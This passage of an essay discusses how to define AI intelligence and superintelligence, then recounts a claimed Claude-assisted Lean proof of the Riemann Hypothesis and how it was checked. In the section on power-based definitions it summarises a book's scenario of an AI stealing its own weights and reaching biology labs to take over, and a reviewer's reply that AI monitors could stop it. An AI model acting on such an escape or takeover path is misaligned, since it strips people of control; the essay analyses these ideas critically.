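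A bad test can also make a machine look worse than it is. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance on a particular occasion. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves. Researchers accept this about people, but they often take a model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "auxiliary oversight" because researchers overlook some other factor that caused the failure.

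One example comes from a 2022 study in which people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in long sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Another dispute shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an unfair obstacle. In one study, models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what should MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers blamed counting, which the models couldn't do reliably without a programming tool. Counting letters does seem different from seeing an analogy, but somebody who can solve a puzzle only in the familiar alphabet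 has a limited grasp of it.

Almost any failure could be excused in this way. The excuse is most convincing when the obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested and removing it improves the score, as happened with the nested sentences. An employer may not care about the excuse, since the worker has to do the job under ordinary conditions, however well they perform under ideal ones.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours can't show real ability. A model that has learned a general way to add can add, even if no person would do it that way, but a model that has only memorised a list of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum that isn't listed. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research, but not as requirements that every mind has to meet.

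### A standard that moves

Each side of the debate accuses the other of changing the rules. One charge is that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

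In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they don't think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. No individual person is perfect or knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

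Chen and colleagues assess the evidence in three tiers. The first includes basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation, and the second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They think frontier models have reached both. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen, the lead author, complained that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence". Their comment therefore doesn't support the claim that superintelligence has arrived.

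Part of what the four object to is what philosophers call "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains this as the tendency to judge nonhumans against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For example, people confidently state things they have misremembered, yet some critics treat any such mistake by a model as disqualifying.

The opposite charge is that enthusiasts lower the standard to declare success. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, argue that AGI used to mean robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his co-authors replaced this with success on benchmarks. The history is less clear than they suggest. They rely partly on a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, but Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence in general, which they called "universal", and they thought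 human intelligence was far too limited to represent it.

They also cite studies in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. Those studies date from 2023, so they are poor evidence about 2026 models. But their general point, that answering exam questions isn't the same as doing a job, doesn't depend on those studies.

Other replies concern the comment's logic. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noted that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do, then accuses critics of anthropocentric bias when they say that AGI requires a body. If controlling a body is a cognitive task that humans do, the comment's own definition seems to include it. The comment could exclude it, but "almost all cognitive tasks" would then mean whichever tasks the comment selected. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects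 that the comment shifts between general intelligence and the term AGI.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A big enough table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and a machine that looked up its answers there would pass any written test without being intelligent. The table would be far too large to exist, since covering conversations of 1,000 characters, with 30 characters to choose from, would take about 10^1477 entries. But Maudlin's example does show that intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, a theory of mind, and says that AGI is here only "if we squint". Neither objection counts for much against a definition of superintelligence based on performance, because a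 table with better war plans than any general's would be as dangerous to the other side as an intelligent machine with the same plans.

Experts who build the systems also disagree. Weeks before the comment appeared, Hassabis said at Davos that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

Changing a standard is sometimes justified. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so they were right to stop using chess as a test. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation, may also be losing its value as a test. In a 2025 experiment, judges talked to a person and a machine and had to pick the person. When the machine was GPT-4.5, they picked it 73 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would have been picked about 50 per cent of the time, so the judges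 must have been responding to something other than accurate resemblance, such as charm or a convincing manner.

A change to a definition is harder to justify when it comes only after the result and has no other explanation. The simplest protection is to apply each definition as its author wrote it, with its date. Bostrom's 1998 definition, for example, hasn't become stricter since. This doesn't help with people who never gave a definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the chief executives announcing the singularity had defined what they meant.

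### Where the comparison with people matters

People have practical reasons to compare machines with themselves, even if no neutral observer would choose humans as the unit of intelligence. One is control, since our ability to supervise a machine depends on whether we can understand its plans, notice its deceptions and stop it if necessary. Marcus says that we can still shut AI systems down if we want to, but this depends on how people's abilities compare with those of current machines, and it might not be true of a future machine.

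Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence isn't either, and that humans still far outclass chimpanzees. We didn't have to beat every animal at every mental task to take control of their habitats. Squirrels' memory for acorns, for example, has done little to protect their habitats from development.

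When the concern is control, the machine should be compared with the strongest group of people who could oppose it, using all the tools they have. When the concern is employment, it should be compared with the worker an employer would otherwise hire, who may be quite ordinary. A slightly worse machine may still get the job if it costs a hundredth as much. Employers can also get the comparison wrong. Marcus describes companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again.

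Safety decisions often depend on a comparison with people too. Before a hospital lets a machine read scans, it has to know whether the machine would miss more tumours than its radiologists do. A company defending its network has to know whether an AI attacker can find a weakness before its own staff do. The attacker could succeed even if it were much worse than people at unrelated tasks.

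## Definitions that do not mention humans

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without choosing any mind as the yardstick, so that one measure could apply to a person, a dog, a chess engine and a machine unlike any of them. If they succeeded, nobody would need to argue about which humans to compare a machine with.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute measure, because a ranking like IQ would shift every year as new machines appeared.

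An agent here is anything that receives information and chooses actions. Its environment sends it observations and numerical rewards that show how well it is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. With some imagination, one can describe almost any game, exam or job this way.

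Legg and Hutter's formula for the agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and the sum covers all of the infinitely many environments that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and it can't exceed 1.

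K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) converts this length into a weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an agent's score depends mostly on how it does in simple environments.

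Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so they have to be weighted. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter took as a sign that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Intelligence tests are weak evidence for a universal measure, since people wrote them for other people.

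The formula gives sensible results in some simple cases. Deep Blue would score very low, because it would get almost no reward outside chess, and the formula gives little weight to environments as complex as chess. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher. A high score therefore requires breadth, without anyone having to list the domains.

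### Changing the weights

Much depends on the weights. For example, if only three environments matter, and their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
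| Third | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 0.575 | 0.55 |

Agent A wins narrowly, although it does worse in two of the three environments. If the first and third environments swap weights and the agents stay the same, A's score falls to 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.275 and B's rises to 0.0625 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6625, which puts B well ahead.

Weights can change like this because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that sets up a chess game might need only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, but it would need thousands in a language without one. Legg and Hutter therefore had to define K relative to a "reference machine", a general-purpose computer that runs the programs.

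Any such computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching computers adds at most the length of that program to K. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter to the complexity of a very long string, but even ten extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large. Any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, scores almost zero on some others.

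To prove this for AIXI, suppose that its first action is to press a left-hand button, and that one environment never rewards an agent that presses left first but gives full reward to any other agent. If we then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for all the others, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by pressing right scores at least 0.999.

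That machine is obviously rigged, and in practice researchers could agree to use some ordinary programming language, but nobody has found a principle that makes one machine the natural choice. Requiring the machine to be easy to imitate on an ordinary computer doesn't help, because someone has to choose the ordinary computer. Rigging doesn't require a very strange machine either, since in the example it makes every other environment's program only about ten bits longer.

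Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can lead in every environment when the test includes all those a computer could simulate. For any agent, even one that does nothing, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes agents that act differently. An agent can therefore lead overall only under a particular choice of weights. This means Felten's reply to Kelly, that someone who leads on every skill leads under any weighting, doesn't justify the ranking either.

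Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Running all the shorter programs to see whether any of them gives the same output would not work, because some would run forever and no general method can tell which ones. A tester can only estimate the score, for example by generating random programs and using them as environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a prototype test and tried it on several artificial agents.

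### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence depends on what an agent achieves, regardless of how it became able to do so. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score close to the maximum by storing a table of what AIXI would do up to some fixed step. Like Maudlin's table of conversations, this one would be impractically large, but an agent using it would not have to work anything out.

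That agent would score very low under François Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system has built in before it starts), experience (what it learns from) and generalisation difficulty (how far the task differs from anything it has practised). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure more simply as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

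Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and courses of training, but its central calculation divides a task's difficulty by the sum of the system's priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, which has a difficulty of 0.6 for both. One has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. The other has the same priors but experience of 5.8, so it scores 0.6 / 6, or 0.1. By this measure, the first system is ten times as intelligent as the second, although they play equally well.

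Chollet divides by experience because developers can otherwise increase a system's skill just by training it more. AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games would greatly lower its score. But Chollet also measures these quantities by the length of programs, so testers can't compute his formula exactly either, and they use puzzles instead.

Definitions that do not mention humans still involve them when someone has to choose the tasks. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar built-in knowledge to start with. His ARC-AGI puzzles do this. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and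 how to count. Most people find them easy, partly because Chollet chose knowledge that people already have.

A person's experience is also hard to measure, because it is unclear whether to count years of sight and touch and the evolution of the brain. Chollet proposes comparing people with machines that have similar priors, but this means modeling the machine's starting point on ours.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this approach compares AI systems with an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, and measures how much data each needs rather than how well each can eventually do. An ordinary person is a much lower standard than Bostrom's best human, but the test is hard to pass simply by collecting more training data. The paper also warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The latest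 version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games instead of fixed grids, which widens the class but doesn't remove the concern.

Learning efficiency may also be only one part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, praises Chollet's definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Suppose a machine needed a million times as much data as a person, got it, and then outperformed the best scientists in every field. Bostrom would call it superintelligent, while Chollet's measure might rate it below a child. The low rating would matter if the machine had to learn something new quickly, but it would matter little to anyone competing with the machine in fields it had already learned.

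### Mistakes that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency relative to an observer, described above as a test of quality of thought, requires neither weights nor a count of experience. Arbital calls the part about unpredictable errors epistemic efficiency and the part about unbeatable strategies instrumental efficiency.

Magnus Carlsen is instrumentally efficient at chess relative to most people. If he makes a move that looks like a mistake, an amateur should look for what she has missed. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stresses that this kind of efficiency requires a large difference in skill. An opponent who is only slightly better than you will win most of your games but will still make blunders you can recognise. Carlsen is not efficient relative to Stockfish, which can find better moves than his.

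Market prices are the usual example of epistemic efficiency. Suppose an investor buys Nintendo shares because he likes the Super Mario games. The people selling to him know about the games too, and if they didn't, the first fund to learn of them would have bought shares until the price went up. The price may still be wrong, but he has no reason to think it is too low rather than too high. A market isn't instrumentally efficient, however, because it doesn't choose between plans, so it can't do things like design a nuclear reactor.

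Efficiency doesn't require perfect knowledge. Even very advanced aliens couldn't state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But we couldn't expect their estimate to be 10 per cent too low because they had forgotten how light hydrogen is. They would already have considered anything we could think of.

One test of epistemic efficiency is to ask an observer to guess whether each of an agent's forecasts is too high or too low. If she is right 65 times out of 100, the agent is probably not efficient relative to her, because random guessing would do that well in fewer than one in 500 such tests. But the size of the errors matters too. If a share price usually rises slightly and occasionally falls a lot, it can be efficient even though she guesses its direction correctly on most days. A better test is whether she can make money by betting against the agent.

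Instrumental efficiency is harder to check, because the observer's plan may fail for reasons she can't see. Arbital's essay treats a chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary player, but less certainly so relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. Outside games, the observer often can't try her plan and the system's from the same starting position.

One commenter under the essay objected that efficiency is enough for many of the effects people associate with superintelligence, but almost none of them require it. A machine could transform the economy or become dangerous while still making some errors people could predict. A reply defended the idea as an answer to people who expect a very capable AI to overlook something obvious. The AI in the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* wasn't efficient relative to the film's audience. It tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the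 sky and dropping it, and GPT-4o listed many better methods when Yudkowsky and Soares asked for them in December 2024.

Relative efficiency is a good reason to distrust predictions that a superintelligence will make a particular silly mistake, but it is too strict a test of when a machine has become dangerous. It also always requires an observer. A system can be efficient relative to a beginner, a grandmaster or nobody at all, and relative efficiency defines superintelligence only when the observer is all of humanity.

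### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, compares this to defining an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster on a wheel have almost no parts in common, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, a brain, a stock market and a chess program can all do some of the work of intelligence.

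Testers can score predictions fairly objectively by comparing them with what happens, but they have to choose the scoring rule carefully. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky. If her score is the probability she gave to the correct answer, her honest forecast scores an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. She would average 0.8 by claiming to be certain of a blue sky, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

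Using the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. Her honest forecast has an average score of about −0.50, while claiming 99 per cent certainty lowers it to −0.93. If she claims complete certainty and is wrong, her score is minus infinity. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the tester asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground in one question or in two successive questions.

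We can rank two forecasters on the same questions without referring to any human score. But someone still has to choose the questions, and the ranking can depend on that choice. For example, a model might be better than any person at predicting the next word of a web page but worse at predicting the result of a new experiment.

Steering is harder to score because success depends on the goal. Two opposing generals may be equally skilful and want opposite results. Someone who ends up with a pineapple pizza has steered well only if he wanted pineapple. In chess the rules set the goal, but in other tasks a machine that does badly might be incompetent or might be steering toward a different goal, and its results alone may not show which.

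Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have built their conclusion into their definition. If intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system must shape the world. Reason points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't clear the traffic.

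Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction often requires steering. To predict how a new material will behave, a scientist may have to design an apparatus, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Google Maps doesn't have to do this because people have already decided what data to collect. So Reason is right that some useful prediction needs little steering, but its examples don't show that a system could make new discoveries without any. A system can also be intelligent under this definition without being a threat. Stockfish, for example, steers extremely well, but only towards checkmate. Whether a more general system would have goals that extend into the rest of the world depends on how people build and train it.

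The definition covers minds of any kind, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence by comparing it with humans. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) quotes them as saying that it would exceed "every human at almost every mental task". He also quotes a description of it as "smarter than humanity collectively", a much harder standard.

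### Definitions by power

A definition could instead call a system superintelligent if it could defeat humanity in a conflict. The Sanders–Casar bill's second criterion, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is close to this, and Noah Smith has also linked superintelligence to control of the planet. In this definition, humans are opponents rather than a standard for measuring thought. The definition doesn't need a list of domains or a scale of intelligence, and it directly addresses the outcome that worries many supporters of a ban.

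Its main weakness is that power depends on more than intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But soldiers today aren't much cleverer than soldiers were in 1825. The modern army would win because it has better weapons, which other people spent two centuries developing. A superintelligence might invent better weapons itself, but it would need time, materials and somewhere to build them.

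Kraus makes a similar objection to the book's story of an AI that takes over the world. In the story, the AI steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and gets access to biological laboratories. Better security at the company or the laboratories might have stopped it, as might cheap AI monitors that read everything it wrote. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, and some might help people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could keep those agents on their side, but they accept on the If Anyone Builds It website that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power.

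If superintelligence meant being able to prevail, a program might qualify while connected to the internet and stop qualifying when someone disconnected it or a laboratory changed its locks. Even a simple timer with no intelligence could destroy humanity if it were connected to a large enough nuclear arsenal.

A power-based definition could partly solve this problem by fixing the starting resources, as a handicap does in chess. Carlsen can give an ordinary player a rook at the start and probably still win, and the largest handicap he can overcome roughly measures his advantage in skill. Similarly, a system that could prevail with only an internet connection and $1,000 would have to be much more intelligent than one that needed control of an army. But skill can't replace resources completely, because even the best possible player can't win a game of chess with only a king.

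Nobody could safely run the full contest. Researchers would have to estimate its result from smaller tests of skills such as hacking, persuasion and planning, and judge how well success in each would carry over to the real world. They would also have to limit humanity to the technology of a fixed date, as Genewein and colleagues did, or the standard would keep rising.

### Where "super" begins

A universal intelligence score lies between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't set a threshold for superintelligence. Legg and Hutter described AIXI, the agent with the maximum score, as "super intelligent". Nobody can build AIXI, because choosing its actions would require computing Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no algorithm can do. Someone would therefore have to choose a threshold below the maximum before any system that can be built could count as a superintelligence.

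The obvious way to decide is to give people the same test, but Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would do. They expected people to succeed in extremely simple environments. But they noted that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare quite well with us. If so, a machine could exceed the human score and still be useless at most of what people do. The same could happen on any measure that gives little weight to the tasks people care about.

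Thermometers have a similar limitation. They can rank any two objects by temperature, but doctors define a fever by comparison with the normal temperature of a human body. That comparison is reasonable because the patients are human, but it means the threshold comes from human bodies and not from physics.

Perfection is a threshold that doesn't mention people, but it is a poor test of superintelligence. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses, and we can check whether a program meets that standard. But an attentive ten-year-old can meet it too, so meeting it doesn't show superintelligence. For most real tasks, such as running a company or curing a disease, we don't know what perfect performance would be, so we couldn't tell how close a machine had come.

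Another candidate is a machine's ability to design a better machine, which Good thought would start an intelligence explosion. But a very simple program can make small improvements to its own code, so the definition would have to specify how large or fast the improvements must be. These are usually judged against the pace of human engineers.

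## Where current systems outperform the best humans

It is easiest to compare a machine with people on problems that people have long failed to solve, because nobody has to be recruited for a test. Mathematics has many such problems, and in 2026 general-purpose AI models helped to solve some of them. The evidence from other fields is weaker, because some of it compares the models with people who were good but not the best, and some of it doesn't include people.

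### The Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians can use this function to study primes because it also equals a product with one factor for each prime. They extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and look for its zeros, the values of *s* that make it 0. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros. Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

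The positions of the zeros determine how far the count of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. In *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, Datta (2026) compares the 78,498 primes up to a million with an estimate of about 78,627, which is 129 too many and comes from a method that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to a large number *x* is less than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π. That limit is about 550 for the primes up to a million, and about 1.1 million for the roughly 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. Computers had confirmed that more than ten trillion zeros were where Riemann expected, but one exception further out would have disproved the hypothesis, so it needed a proof.

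In August 2026, Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, still couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis. When staff asked an unreleased version to do so, it produced a lesser result about the zeta function, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

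On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had discovered a proof, working with Claude. He also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. His timeline of the main steps covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

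Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as (*x* − 1)^5 does at *x* = 1 because the factor *x* − 1 occurs five times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge instead used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, understood him to credit Claude with the whole idea. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out that its length had to be roughly a square root of the quantity under study.

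A toy calculation shows why the length could matter so much. Suppose the error in the count of primes were at most *x*/*m* + *m* for a chain of length *m*. For *x* = 1,000,000, chains of length 10 and 100,000 both give a limit of 100,010, while a chain of length 1,000, the square root of *x*, gives a limit of 2,000. The real argument is far more complicated, but it also has a gain that grows with the length of the chain and a loss that grows faster.

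Alpöge wrote that he had directed Claude towards a promising approach, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he hadn't mastered large parts of the mathematics, and warned that his summary of Claude's part, drawn from a machine-written text, "might make zero sense".

These admissions make him more credible, since a mathematician has little reason to understate his share of the most famous proof in his field. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof the day after its stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical interpretation was false. Others can check the proof by computer without trusting him, but that check doesn't show who had which idea.

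### What the Lean checks establish

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of publishing a paper. Lean is a programming language that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Users write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. A written proof can leave out a step that any specialist would find obvious, but the kernel rejects a proof with such a gap.

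Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof made by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that volunteers then ran:

| Question | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? | People read the definitions | It states the classical hypothesis |
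| Does the code compile? | Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others compiled it | All 175,187 files compiled |
| Does it prove that exact theorem? | Two comparison programs | Both found a match |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several other checkers, written independently | Every check that finished accepted the proof |

The first and third questions guard against proving the wrong theorem. If somebody redefined "real part" so that it always equalled 1/2, the hypothesis would take one line to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. Alpöge's final theorem uses a statement that was already in Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement the year before, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.

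Volunteers also tested the definition by deriving a known consequence from it. They combined the proof with earlier Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 · *n* · ln ln *n*. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,877. A faulty definition of the hypothesis would probably not have led to the right inequality.

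On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint declaration. It certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The volunteers had run the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check.

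Hindustan Times gives two reasons why using Lean to check Claude's work isn't circular, even though both are computer programs and Lean has had bugs. Different programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Lean's checker also follows exact rules, whereas Claude works statistically. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

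A little doubt remains. Maier noted that a few of the longest runs, including the comparison Buzzard was waiting for, were still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. Those runs matter less now because a shorter version of the proof has since passed the same kinds of check.

The certified result is narrower than some headlines suggested. The joint statement covers the classical hypothesis. Four further theorems in the code cover Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a much larger family of functions. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to part of that family. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension assumes three outside theorems, and that somebody still had to confirm that the code states them correctly.

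### The 250,000 pages and the shorter proofs

Early reports gave the length of the written proof as more than 250,000 pages. In his note, Alpöge had cited a draft of that length as his reason for releasing only code. On 23 November he wrote on X that the page count was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard quotes him as saying that he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to this problem. He also accepted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The joke does not affect whether the proof is valid, because nobody used a written version to check it.

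The code does run to 17 million lines, but that length makes the argument look harder than it is. Volunteers found that only 6.6 per cent of the code belongs to the final argument and that the rest builds tools for it, many of which are established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Deleting unused code removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version didn't compile.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines with explanatory notes and one of about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original length. Sernau said he had expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and condensed it again. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and that the researchers mostly gave direction. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented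 machine. An ordinary 12-core computer can compile the new one in an hour or two, so many more people can check it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had checked it by 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

A readable proof is harder to produce. Formal proofs tend to be longer than written ones, by a ratio called the de Bruijn factor, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. Nobody can calculate that ratio here until the written proof is finished. Rubinstein has published a 265-page account, made with the help of three AI systems, but several of its intermediate results still lack proofs that people can follow. He has also set out the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers of primes but limited in size. This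 is a strong constraint. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576.

Two longer versions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI. By the end of November, no independent person had reviewed either in full, and by early December no journal had yet published a complete, readable account. The number theorist and Fields medalist James Maynard said he was "super excited" about the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody fully understood it yet.

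The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," said its president, Martin Bridson, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication in a recognised outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. An award before late 2028 is therefore unlikely even if the proof is sound, so the lack of an award before then isn't evidence against the proof.

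### How much of the proof was Claude's

Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician who had tried since 1859 had managed to do. The experts in Genewein and colleagues' imaginary contest would get only ten years for a problem, and mathematicians had much longer, so this is about as close to a real run of that contest as anyone could find. The match is imperfect because many number theorists thought the hypothesis too difficult to be worth years of their careers. It is also only one problem, whereas Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence covers virtually every human activity.

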